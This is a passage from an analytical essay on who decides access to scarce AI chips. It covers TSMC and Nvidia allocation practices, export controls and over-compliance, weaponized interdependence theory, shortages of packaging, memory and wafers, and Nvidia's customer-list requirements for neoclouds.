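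TSMC may now apply a similar test. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) repeats a claim that TSMC considers a customer's finances and the progress of its data center when allocating capacity. TSMC reportedly sets a credit limit based on the customer's balance sheet and wants cash for anything above it. The claim comes from a Chinese technology site citing industry sources, so it deserves some caution. Wccftech's *TSMC's 3nm Chip Capacity Has Become So Constrained* cites a report in the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes that only long-term, "loyal" customers are getting chips from one of TSMC's most advanced processes. Rewarding loyalty is ordinary business, but it is hard on new AI chip companies, which haven't existed long enough to be long-term customers.

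Nvidia also has some influence over which customers have buildings ready for its chips, even if it then serves those customers in strict order. Huang told Patel that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's support, and that Nscale and Nebius, two other neoclouds, would not be where they are. If Nvidia invests in a cloud company or promises to rent its unsold capacity, the company can borrow more easily, build sooner and take delivery earlier.

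A customer that knows Nvidia's plans can also order earlier than one that doesn't. The cloud companies had that advantage in 2024. Later in the same interview with Patel, Huang said that Nvidia makes sure American AI labs are "the first to hear about" its newest technology and have "the first chance to buy it". He was defending chip sales to China, so he had a reason to stress how well Nvidia treats Americans. Still, if he meant it, Nvidia is choosing which customers can order first, even setting aside reports that it departs from the rule in other ways.

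## The view that governments decide and companies carry it out

Huang has to argue for selling chips to China because the American government can forbid it, which suggests that Nvidia alone doesn't decide who gets its chips. Some political scientists and lawyers think that companies control important networks only because governments let them, and that a government can redirect that control when it wants to. If so, a supplier that turns a customer away may be carrying out the American government's decision rather than its own.

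The best-known theory behind this view is weaponized interdependence, which the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) developed from the history of banking and the internet.

### How companies build hubs and governments use them

Farrell and Newman argue that global networks, such as those linking banks or computers, tend to become very unequal as they grow, with most traffic eventually going through a few hubs. A new bank, for example, wants to join whichever system most other banks already use, which makes that system more useful to the next bank. The companies that build the hubs want efficiency and profit, but they also unintentionally give governments a way to put pressure on people far outside their borders.

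A government can use a hub to watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer could see everyone. A government can also cut somebody off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the government needs jurisdiction over the hub, and laws and agencies at home that allow it to give the order.

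Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions used it. In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked for SWIFT's records, and SWIFT refused. It resisted government pressure for much of the decade. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the data, which was especially hard to resist because SWIFT kept a copy of its records in Virginia. In March 2012 the European Union prohibited SWIFT from serving certain Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them.

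Governments have also forced SWIFT to admit a customer. SWIFT had turned away La Poste, the French post office, saying it wasn't a traditional bank. The European Commission concluded in 1997 that SWIFT had a monopoly, and SWIFT agreed to change its membership rules. So a customer refused by a dominant private network could appeal to a regulator, although a startup might not survive the wait for a ruling.

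The United States had jurisdiction over most of the big internet companies and used it to collect enormous amounts of information, but it rarely made them cut anyone off. It had committed itself to leaving online business largely alone, it lacked the legal tools to give such orders, and it thought an open internet served its interests. A government therefore needs more than a hub on its territory to control access.

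The theory also doesn't cover markets with many suppliers, such as oil. An article from the Japan Economic Foundation gives the example of coal. If Australia stopped selling coal to China, China would buy it elsewhere at a higher price, whereas a global bank that loses access to the dollar clearing system has no good substitute.

### Does compute have hubs?

Advanced chips look more like dollar clearing than coal. Beaumier and Cartwright (2024), in *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, divide the chip industry into four networks: design, materials, manufacturing equipment and assembled chips. They find that the United States is central only in design, and it accounted for only 13% of world trade in assembled chips in 2019. Yet it cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips, including those made in other countries.

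It could do so because American export controls also apply to foreign companies that use American components, equipment, technology or software (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, *Securing Technological Leadership?*). A factory in Taiwan may therefore need permission from Washington to sell to a customer in China. But American control had a gap, because the targeted Chinese companies bought more lithography machines from ASML. The Dutch government restricted those exports only several years later, under heavy American pressure.

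Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2025) argue in *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* that the hubs in cloud computing are companies rather than places. Amazon's data centers are spread around the world, but American law can apply to them because Amazon is American. The US government can demand data that an American cloud company stores abroad, and could forbid the company from serving a sanctioned customer.

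Lehdonvirta and colleagues also counted the data centers that three American and three Chinese cloud companies had in each country in October 2023. Countries with a history of conflict with the United States or China were much less likely to host that power's cloud companies, even after allowing for the effect of conflict on trade. They think this fits better with host governments choosing for themselves than with the two powers imposing a choice. So if governments decide who gets compute, quite a few governments may be involved.

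*States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, by the legal scholar Daugirdas, makes the broader claim that states decide whether private actors get access, and can reverse those decisions later. She wrote it for a Washington University symposium that asked whether corporations and algorithms are the new sovereigns, and her answer is no. Most of the essay concerns access to international organizations, but she thinks the same is true of AI. In 2021 the Chinese government cracked down on digital platforms, which cut the value of Chinese technology companies by a trillion dollars. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the administration objected to Anthropic's limits on how its AI could be used.

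These cases show that a government can badly hurt a technology company, which few people doubt. They are weaker evidence about who chooses among ordinary customers. Daugirdas relies on governments' "latent power to change course", but if a government could reorder Nvidia's waiting list and never looks at it, it isn't deciding who comes first. This latent power is also as hard to test as the unused power that other writers attribute to companies.

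### How a government acts through a company

A license rule is the easiest method to recognize because a published rule, an application and an official answer make it clear who decided. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations, which it began in 1997 to keep weapons of mass destruction from spreading. Selling controlled goods to a listed organization requires a license, and the department usually starts from a presumption of refusal. After it listed SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, that presumption covered equipment needed only for the most advanced chips.

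An informal request is much harder to trace. During protests in Iran in 2009, an American official who believed protesters were using Twitter to organize asked the company to postpone a technical shutdown. Farrell and Newman treat this as an exception and say the government didn't publicly repeat it. But if an official called a cloud company about one of its customers today, outsiders would probably see only the company's decision.

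Governments can also threaten new rules. In February 2012, a month before the European Union acted, a US Senate committee adopted language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks. In 2018 the US government threatened SWIFT again, this time over the European Union's opposition. SWIFT dropped important Iranian institutions, and its public explanation, that it was protecting the stability of the financial system, made this look like a private decision.

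Governments can also influence companies more gently, with money. The CHIPS Act of 2022 authorized $280 billion to support American chip research and manufacturing, according to Crosignani and colleagues. A government that pays for part of a factory can ask for something in return, such as priority for certain customers, and one that owns shares can argue for what it wants as a shareholder. State ownership used to be common in undersea cables. *Private infrastructure in weaponized interdependence* (Gjesvik, 2022) describes a transatlantic cable built by 48 telecommunications companies, many of them wholly or partly state-owned.

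Finally, a government can make the penalty for breaking a rule so severe that companies stay well away from it.

### Why a company refuses more than the law requires

An American exporter may be liable if a customer that is not on the Entity List passes its goods on to one that is. Even a legal sale therefore carries some risk, and a company may turn the customer away to be safe, which is known as over-compliance.

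Suppose a chip seller would make $2 million in profit on a legal order from an unlisted Chinese company. It thinks there is a 1% chance that the customer will pass the chips on and that the government will punish the seller. The expected penalty is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size, and the seller refuses if that is more than the profit it would lose. (All the numbers are invented.)

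| Penalty if caught | Other buyers waiting? | Profit lost by refusing | Expected penalty | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | no | $2 million | $0.2 million | sell |
| $500 million | no | $2 million | $5 million | refuse |
| $20 million | yes | almost none | $0.2 million | refuse |

The law allows the sale in every row. With the $500 million penalty, the seller refuses any customer whose risk is above 0.4% (2 ÷ 500). It would turn away 100 customers like this one even though it expected only one of them to cause trouble.

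Small customers do worse, because the penalty doesn't shrink with the order. The seller would earn $200,000 on an order a tenth the size, so it would refuse at any risk above 0.04%. It could investigate the customer to bring the risk down, but a $300,000 investigation would cost more than the whole profit.

The last row is the most relevant to AI chips. When safe domestic buyers are waiting for the same chips, the seller loses almost nothing by refusing a foreign customer, unless it wants that customer's business in later years. Even a modest penalty is then enough to make it refuse. A shortage therefore makes government threats more effective, and an observer who sees only the refusal can't easily tell how much the shortage contributed and how much the threat did.

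There is good evidence that suppliers pull back further than the rules require. Crosignani and colleagues compared American companies that had a newly listed Chinese customer with similar companies that didn't, and found that the affected suppliers became more likely to drop even Chinese customers that weren't on any list. *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), a summary of the same research, reports that terminations of relationships with customers anywhere in China rose by 50% to 75%, while new relationships there fell by 60% to 68%.

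The researchers infer that suppliers feared other customers would re-export the goods, and had also become more aware of the risk of further controls. Some Chinese customers may have left by choice, since American suppliers had become unreliable. The suppliers found no replacement customers in the following three years, and their share prices fell by about 2.5% relative to what the researchers would otherwise have expected, a total loss of $130 billion. A seller with a long waiting list would presumably lose less.

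It is hard to say who decides in these cases, because the government creates the threat but the company chooses which unlisted customers to drop. Another company with a better compliance department might have kept them.

### What companies can do about the rules

People who think companies hold the power reply that companies help to make the rules they obey. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with the Biden administration's export limits. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales to China anyway, and Huang had to lobby the president personally to get the ban dropped, according to Phenomenal World (2025). The episode partly supports both sides. Huang changed the policy, but a company that really controlled access to its chips wouldn't have needed to ask. The H20 also shows that a rule can leave companies room to make their own decisions, since Nvidia chose what to build just inside the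 government's limit.

Gjesvik objects that Farrell and Newman assume companies will go along with their governments. By 2020, when the cable with 48 owners closed, companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon were paying for many of the new cables. He argues that these companies have more bargaining power than the old telephone companies and fewer informal ties to officials. Governments can still exploit the network, but their ability to do so is now "contingent on corporate support".

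Lehdonvirta and colleagues draw on the same research to argue that private ownership gives the owners' home governments legal reach. Both points can be true, because a government can compel a company to do what a statute covers, such as handing over data, and still need the company's goodwill for everything else.

The largest gap in the view that governments decide is that companies make many decisions without government direction. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as "an actor" exploiting its position in a network, which leaves room for companies to do it themselves. SWIFT turned La Poste away and Musk declined to activate Starlink near Crimea, both without a government order. Most decisions about compute are far less dramatic. If two American startups want the same thousand chips next month, export controls don't determine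 which of them gets the chips.

Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, predict a mixture of cooperation and conflict between states and technology companies, and don't expect the companies to replace states. Governments that want AI under national control still depend on private suppliers, and a French government commission admitted in 2024 that public power "appears largely outmatched". This description is probably right in general, but it leaves open who prevails when a government and a supplier want different things.

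### Where the three accounts disagree

The three accounts can't all be right about what is scarce, since a shortage explains a refusal only if the supplier had already promised the chips, or the parts for them, to another customer. They also differ on how much discretion sellers use when orders exceed stock, and on whether companies or governments first moved to restrict foreign customers, especially Chinese ones. A refusal might delay a project by a week or end it, depending on whether the developer can get comparable compute elsewhere or make do with less. The remaining disagreement is whether public rules would allocate compute any better, and a government's ability to overrule a supplier is not evidence that it would choose more wisely.

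## Which parts are scarce, and who was promised them

A chip designer with 1,000 processors but only enough high-bandwidth memory for 600 can finish only 600 accelerators. Whichever part runs out first therefore limits the supply of AI chips, and a company that has already reserved that part has an advantage. Packaging and memory were the scarcest parts in 2025, and the most advanced processor wafers became scarce too in 2026.

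### Packaging and memory in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. To calculate each share, it multiplied estimated chip sales by the amount of silicon, memory or packaging in each model, allowed for chips that fail in manufacturing, and divided the result by the world's supply. It also counted parts in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories, but not in Google's or Amazon's, so the four companies' true share is probably slightly higher.

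The supply figures are rougher. TSMC publishes its revenue from each manufacturing process, and Epoch AI divided that revenue by an estimated price per wafer (a median of $17,500 to $20,000, depending on the process). After adding other foundries' output, it got 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. It measured memory in dollars because Micron had published an estimate of the whole HBM market, $35 billion in 2025. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI drew a straight line between analysts' estimates for the end of 2024 (35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month) and the end of 2025 (65,000 to 75,000), which gave about 600,000 wafers for the year.

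These shares suggest that packaging and memory were the scarce parts. To make twice as many chips, the four companies would have needed 24% of the advanced wafers instead of 12%. Makers of phones and laptops would have had to give up about one wafer in seven, which would have been painful but possible if somebody paid enough. The four companies would also have needed at least 180% of the world's packaging and HBM, which nobody could have supplied at any price without building more factories.

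This reasoning works better for packaging than for memory. Epoch AI compared packaging use with packaging capacity, so a 90% share means TSMC's lines were nearly full. But it compared memory use with memory sales, and companies that buy nearly all HBM would account for over 90% of sales even if the factories were half idle.

Most of the evidence for a memory shortage comes from the companies that make memory. In October 2025 SK Hynix said its memory output for 2026 was "essentially sold out", and in December Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of customers' demand, according to the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Memory makers benefit when customers believe supply is short, but the steep rise in memory prices supports their claims.

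### The move to 3-nanometer wafers

Foundries label each generation of their manufacturing process in nanometers. The numbers no longer measure anything physical, but a lower number means more densely packed circuits. Most AI accelerators sold in 2025, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips, came from TSMC's 5-nanometer family. In 2026 Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all moved major products to 3 nanometers at about the same time, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. Apple and Qualcomm wanted many of the same wafers for phones.

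The Decoder's figures come from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimates that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. The 60% isn't directly comparable with the 12%, which also covers 5-nanometer wafers. By Epoch AI's count, 3-nanometer wafers made up about 41% of the combined total at the end of 2025 (445,000 of 1,085,000). Since 60% of 41% is about 25%, AI's share of all advanced wafers has probably at least doubled. The designers have also moved to 3-nanometer wafers, where the supply is smaller and their demand has a larger effect.

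TSMC was slow to prepare for the AI boom, which began in late 2022. Its yearly investment didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025, and SemiAnalysis doesn't expect it to meet demand fully for at least two more years. In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said customers wanted three times as many 3-nanometer wafers as the company could make.

That "three times" figure may include orders that customers padded because they expected to get less. Reports that some customers offered double the usual price are better evidence of a shortage, because few companies would pay that for wafers they didn't need. SemiAnalysis also expected TSMC to run its 3-nanometer lines at over 100% of capacity in the second half of 2026, which is possible because TSMC sends some manufacturing steps to its other plants.

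Even so, AI companies can still take wafers from other buyers, which they couldn't do with packaging in 2025. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the 3-nanometer wafers used for smartphones would make about 700,000 Rubin chips, Nvidia's newest, or 1.5 million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs. Rising memory prices made phones more expensive and weakened demand for them, so TSMC could move some of this capacity to AI chips, but it still had to decide which AI customer would get it.

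| Part | Late 2025 | Late 2026 | Main evidence for late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | Nearly full | Still short, despite large expansion | Unnamed industry sources |
| High-bandwidth memory | Suppliers sold out for 2026 | Nvidia's biggest supply problem | Nvidia's statements to investors |
| 3-nanometer wafers | Requests three times capacity | Still short | SemiAnalysis and unnamed industry sources |

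Chen (2026) reported in September, in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, that TSMC's 3nm and 2nm wafers and its CoWoS packaging were all in short supply. The packaging and wafer entries for late 2026 are based partly on that report. The packaging shortage has eased fastest. Analysts expected TSMC's packaging capacity to reach 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, over 40% more than a year earlier if the midpoint of each year's range is right. Memory supply is harder to expand, partly because HBM takes up about three times as much factory capacity as ordinary memory, and the newest type of HBM may take up almost four times as much.

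Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that its customers' forecasts implied its sales would double the following year, but that it expected growth of about 70% because its suppliers couldn't keep up. *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) puts the difference at more than $100 billion of equipment. It also reports that waiting times varied widely. An unnamed director at one reseller described waits of 8 to 12 months. Another reseller said Dell and MSI quoted 12 to 16 weeks, while Supermicro could deliver certain models in about two weeks because it had taken the risk of ordering them in advance.

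### Buying a place years ahead

Big customers usually start working with TSMC on an advanced process two to three years before production, according to the Institute for Progress. HBM suppliers settle volumes and prices about 6 to 12 months ahead. A startup that learns in January that it needs a custom chip by summer is therefore about two years late, and may also be too late to get the memory.

The simplest way to reserve supply is to pay early. A prepayment gives the supplier cash and moves some of the risk of a slump to the customer. A long-term agreement, in which the supplier commits to provide a quantity and the buyer commits to take it, also shifts some of that risk but doesn't require all the money at once. Both arrangements favor companies that can borrow cheaply and predict their sales.

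Companies can also design products together, which makes it harder for either side to leave. Nvidia, for example, uses versions of TSMC's 4-nanometer process customized for its chips. Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, an American chip company that books TSMC capacity on Google's behalf. Marvell does the same for Microsoft and Amazon. These arrangements help cloud companies that lack Nvidia's long history with TSMC, but Google's place in the queue then depends partly on how well Broadcom negotiates.

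The most expensive method is to pay for the supplier's new plant. In October 2026 Nvidia announced billion-dollar deals with six suppliers (Uko, 2026, *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*). The deals cover packaging, testing, optical parts that carry data between chips, and substrates, the layered bases that connect a packaged chip to a circuit board. The added supply should arrive in 2027 and 2028. Nvidia has since announced agreements with two more substrate makers, Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics.

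How a reservation affects rivals depends on whether it adds supply or only claims it. If Nvidia books a packaging line that already exists, another company can't use it. If Nvidia pays for a line that nobody would otherwise have built, its rivals may be no worse off, and they might benefit if Nvidia stops competing for the old lines. The October deals seem to do both, since they help suppliers expand and also reserve capacity for Nvidia.

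In October 2025, Nvidia had $50.3 billion in commitments to reserve supply and capacity. By November 2026 it had $390 billion, or $540 billion including commitments to customers, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The supply and capacity commitments grew almost eightfold while Nvidia's quarterly revenue only doubled, though the $50.3 billion and $390 billion totals may not cover exactly the same things.

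Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion with a gross margin of 74.8%, so the goods it sold cost it about $29 billion. At that rate, $390 billion would pay for more than three years of supplies. If sales grow 70% next year, to roughly $700 billion, and costs stay at a quarter of revenue, it would pay for a little over two years. Nvidia must expect the shortage to last or want to make sure it doesn't run short itself, and probably both.

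Nvidia's supply commitments rose by almost $250 billion in a single quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*. SemiAnalysis attributes most of the increase to memory. The article describes the commitments as a strategy that "effectively denies its rivals access to sufficient production capacity". The commitments show only what Nvidia has agreed to buy, and a company that expects to sell $700 billion of equipment needs a lot of memory. But when suppliers are sold out, the supply one customer secures is unavailable to others, whatever that customer intended.

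Nvidia also influences how much capacity there is to reserve. Its forecasts help TSMC decide how much to build, and ASML then uses TSMC's plans to decide how many machines to make. "If I can convince TSMC, ASML will be convinced," Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Says Manufacturing Bottlenecks Are a ‘2–3 Year Problem.’* (2026). A smaller chip designer's forecast could be just as accurate but have much less effect on these decisions.

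### Who got less than they asked for

Nvidia reserved about 800,000 to 850,000 packaging wafers for 2026, which the Institute for Progress describes as more than half of TSMC's expected output. The true share could be much higher. If TSMC's capacity rises steadily between the year-end estimates that Epoch AI uses, its total for the year would be 930,000 to 1.1 million wafers, and Nvidia's share would be between 72% and 91%. Packaging by other companies would lower the share, and Nvidia may not receive every wafer it reserved. "More than half" is a safe estimate, but people outside TSMC and Nvidia can't be very confident in a more exact number.

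In late 2025 TSMC reportedly couldn't provide all the packaging that Google had requested through Broadcom. Google is one of the richest companies in the world, so this is good evidence that money alone didn't determine who got packaging that year. It is weaker evidence that anyone set out to hold Google back, because Nvidia may simply have asked sooner.

AMD's position is harder to establish, because neither AMD nor TSMC publishes how many packaging wafers AMD requested. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that the bank Morgan Stanley expects AMD to use more packaging in 2027 and Nvidia's share to fall as TSMC expands. Chen's industry sources say Amazon's chip design unit has gained more 3-nanometer capacity, although Nvidia and Apple still dominate. If these reports are right, Nvidia's reservations haven't permanently locked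 out its rivals. Like Nvidia, TSMC has good reason to avoid depending on a few buyers.

A shortfall of wafers can mean a surprisingly large number of missing chips. Suppose a designer asks for 100,000 packaging wafers and gets 80,000. (The numbers in this example are invented, except for the size of the wafer.)

1. A standard wafer is 300 millimeters across, so its area is about 70,700 square millimeters.
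2. Each accelerator needs a rectangle of 2,800 square millimeters on which to join its processor and memory. Dividing the areas gives 25, but rectangles fit badly on a circle, so only 20 fit.
3. One in twenty fails, which leaves 19 working accelerators per wafer.
4. The 20,000 missing wafers would have made 380,000 accelerators (20,000 × 19).

The designer loses 380,000 accelerators only if it had processors and memory for all of them. If it had enough memory for only 200,000 more, it loses 200,000, and extra packaging wouldn't have let it build the other 180,000. The world may lose none, because TSMC would have used the 20,000 wafers for another company's chips. A shortage like this can therefore affect who gets to build AI as well as how much AI gets built.

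### When chips for China mean fewer for American buyers

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, studied one such trade-off in detail in March 2026. The US government had decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an older but still powerful chip. The rule required sellers to certify that exports wouldn't delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. But it included no method for checking those claims, so the think tank proposed one.

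The think tank treated chips already in stock separately from chips Nvidia had yet to make. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and sales of the H200 and its predecessor, the H100, had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. The think tank therefore found only weak evidence that exporting the stock would deprive American buyers.

But cloud companies' customers still wanted to use H200s. The typical price of renting one rose from about $3.20 an hour to about $4.00 during 2025, even though prices normally fall as a chip ages. Chinese buyers reportedly paid about $27,000 per chip, while online prices in the United States were $30,000 to $34,000 and some large customers could pay as little as $17,000. The think tank's test for diversion is very strict, since it is met if even one American customer would have bought at the Chinese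 price. Only private sales records could show whether any would have.

For new chips, the study set three conditions. The Chinese and American orders must need the same part, that part must be scarce, and it must be one that would otherwise have gone into chips for American customers. The think tank judged that all three very probably held in 2026.

An H200 contains six stacks of HBM, and a B200, a newer Nvidia chip, contains eight stacks of the same type. Each H200 therefore uses the memory for 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 of a B200, so 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. A B200 can do roughly 4,500 trillion operations a second at a common level of precision, and an H200 about 1,979 trillion. For each H200 that goes to China, American customers lose 0.75 × 4,500 = 3,375 trillion operations a second, about 1.7 times what China gains.

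This is an upper limit, as the Institute for Progress acknowledges, because it assumes that memory makers can't increase output to meet the Chinese orders. If they could make half of the memory as additional output, the American loss per H200 would fall from 3,375 to about 1,690, which is less than China's gain of 1,979. America loses more than China gains only if at least 59% of the memory is diverted from B200 production (1,979 ÷ 3,375). That was probably true in early 2026, when suppliers were sold out, but it may not stay true once new factories open.

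The calculation also assumes that memory is the bottleneck for B200 production. The B200 and H200 use different versions of CoWoS packaging, and industry sources say an outside company, Amkor, packages most of the H200s for China. If TSMC's packaging line for B200s was already full, the memory saved by making fewer H200s would have had to wait for packaging.

The best evidence for the trade-off is from March 2026. While Nvidia waited for the Chinese government to approve imports, it reportedly stopped making H200s and used the capacity for its newer Vera Rubin products, which American customers wanted. Later that month, Huang said Nvidia was restarting H200 production. So Nvidia can reserve capacity at TSMC and decide much later which chips to make, and therefore which customers will wait.

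If TSMC instead gave Nvidia extra capacity for H200s, it might make fewer of Google's TPUs or AMD's chips, and TSMC would decide which customer waited. The American rule gives the government a reason to ask about either choice, but only when someone applies to export.

### Was the shortage real?

A November 2026 Wall Street Journal article by Robbie Whelan, Anissa Gardizy and Kate Clark seems to contradict all this. It reported that Huang had told his finance team during the summer that the big cloud companies planned to use other chips, which meant Nvidia had already promised to buy more wafers and memory than it needed. This account of the article comes from Dina (2026), *‘I don’t even need you guys’*.

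*Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose* (Tangermann, 2026) cites another Journal article that described an "avalanche" of incoming wafers and memory. Nvidia reportedly responded by financing smaller cloud companies and data center developers that could buy the resulting chips. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* indicates the scale. Huang resigned in November, and his interim successor, Colette Kress, is expected to cut back on such deals.

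Tangermann goes further than the reporting he cites by suggesting that Nvidia may have created "the illusion of a chip shortage" to justify high prices. But a company that wants to make its product scarce holds it back, and Nvidia was reportedly helping more customers buy its chips. That looks more like an attempt to avoid a surplus without cutting prices.

If so, Nvidia keeps its discretion after the shortage ends. When it has too many chips and won't lower its price, it still decides which customers to lend to or guarantee. A startup that can't pay the full price might get chips because Nvidia supports its cloud company, while an equally good startup using another cloud company gets none.

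The surplus is hard to reconcile with what Nvidia told investors at about the same time. In late August Kress, then the finance chief, said that a lack of supply was holding back growth and that memory was the biggest problem. Perhaps the shortage was immediate, while the surplus was due to arrive in 2027 or 2028. Nvidia might also have had too many wafers and too much memory for one product and too little for another. Less flatteringly, the forecasts Kress cited may have included customers who could buy only with Nvidia's help, in which case Nvidia had partly caused the shortage.

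Nvidia's results since then don't suggest a glut. Revenue rose 20% in the quarter that ended on October 25, and gross margin barely moved, from 75.0% to 74.8%. A company with too many chips would normally have to offer discounts, which would lower its margin. However, sales to customers that Nvidia supports also count as revenue, and much of the supply that worried Huang may not have arrived yet.

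Huang's remarks are mixed evidence on whether the shortage was real. In October he reportedly told a group of neocloud executives, "I could just give all this capacity to Elon! Elon wants it." If Musk would have taken everything, Nvidia had no surplus. But Huang was pressing the executives to charge their customers more and collect the money upfront, so he had reason to exaggerate. He had also said that scarcity was good for Nvidia because customers then have to choose the best product, according to PC Gamer's *I think the fact that everything is scarce is fantastic for us*. This suggests Nvidia had a motive to restrict supply, but it could also profit from a shortage it didn't cause.

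Inventories and rental prices would be better evidence. By Epoch AI's account of its balance sheet, Nvidia held $8.8 billion of finished goods at the end of January 2026, about seven weeks' worth at the previous autumn's rate of sales. These probably included many of the H200s meant for China. If finished goods grow much faster than sales, Nvidia is making chips it can't sell. That test would miss chips that customers have bought but not installed. The AI critic Ed Zitron claims that about half of the chips Nvidia sells are sitting in warehouses, and checking this would require a count of the chips in use.

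Rental prices avoid some of that difficulty, because a developer who pays by the hour wants to use the chip. If chips are scarce, rents should stay high even for older models, as they did in 2025. If Nvidia has financed more capacity than anyone needs, rents should fall as the new data centers open. High rents wouldn't completely rule that out, though, because uninstalled chips would also keep rents high.

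The most useful test is what happens to the wafers and memory that Nvidia no longer wants. If Nvidia gives up part of its reservation and Google or AMD takes it immediately, the shortage was real and Nvidia's bookings affected which companies went short. If nobody takes it and the production lines slow down, demand was lower than the suppliers thought. If Nvidia pays for parts it can't use rather than let a competitor have them, the charge that it manages scarcity would be much harder to dismiss.

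## How Nvidia chooses among buyers and what it asks of them

The Information reported in November 2026 that Nvidia now asks each neocloud for a list of its customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. According to the report, Nvidia can take the chips back if the neocloud's data center then falls behind schedule. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays the report and adds that Nvidia declined to comment and hasn't published the requirements, so the evidence for both rules is one outlet's reporting.

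Nvidia has confirmed some related measures. *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company announced a national security team to assess the risks of its products, services and customers. The same day, Nvidia said that cloud companies outside the United States would have to prove where their Nvidia chips are, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. A customer list could affect every neocloud's place in the queue, while a security check rules out only the customers who fail it.

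### What Nvidia can do with a customer list

Nvidia can use the list innocently, to avoid counting the same demand twice. Suppose a startup needs 2,000 chips and asks three neoclouds for a quote. Each orders 2,000 chips from Nvidia, hoping to win the contract, so Nvidia sees demand for 6,000. If all three have to name the startup, Nvidia can tell that the orders are for the same customer.

This also has a legal use, because American rules and Nvidia's own policy now limit how much capacity a cloud company can rent to Chinese firms. Some sellers of Nvidia chips refuse to supply neoclouds that rent any capacity to them, according to Stan's *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (2026).

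However, the list also shows Nvidia which AI developers are growing, how fast, and which cloud company each one prefers. Nvidia has a financial interest in how some AI companies perform. It took more than $40 billion of equity stakes in them in the first eight months of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia has paused parts of the revenue-sharing programme it launched in July* (2026). A startup that competes with one of those companies may not want Nvidia to see its plans, but it can't rent from a neocloud without appearing on the list.

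Nobody outside Nvidia knows how it compares buyers' customer lists. If it only checks that the customers exist, the lists guard against inflated orders. If it prefers a neocloud with ten startup customers to one with a single large tenant, it is choosing who gets compute two steps down the supply chain.

The power to reclaim chips fits better with Huang's first-in, first-out rule, which already let Nvidia pass over a buyer whose data center wasn't ready. Taking chips back is harsher, though, because the buyer has already arranged loans and signed tenants in the expectation of getting them. Since many sites run late, Nvidia would have to decide which delays to excuse.

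### Why Nvidia cares which clouds grow

Nvidia's largest customers are also designing chips to replace Nvidia's. Nvidia's data center business brought in $89 billion in the quarter it reported in August 2026, including $49 billion from hyperscalers (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). Google and Amazon can move some of that spending to their own accelerators. A neocloud has no chip of its own, so when it wins a customer from Google, the customer's money is more likely to reach Nvidia.

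Hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data center revenue has fallen from 59% to 55%, according to the investor Tunguz. In a single quarter, revenue from hyperscalers rose 13%, or less than $6 billion, while revenue from all other customers rose 25%, or about $8 billion. Tunguz credits neoclouds with most of the growth, but this may overstate their contribution because the other customers also include governments and ordinary businesses.

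The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* seems to describe the opposite trend, with sales relying increasingly on a few buyers, some of which may cut back. Both accounts can be right, because a neocloud that buys $10 billion of chips lowers the hyperscalers' share but also becomes one more customer that Nvidia needs to keep. And if the neocloud rents most of those chips to Microsoft, as CoreWeave did, Nvidia still depends on Microsoft.

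### What selling directly would add

Nvidia has less control over who gets its chips when they are sold inside servers from companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which is how many buyers get them. A server maker that has ordered chips in advance can supply a customer whom Nvidia would have made wait longer, as Supermicro apparently did.

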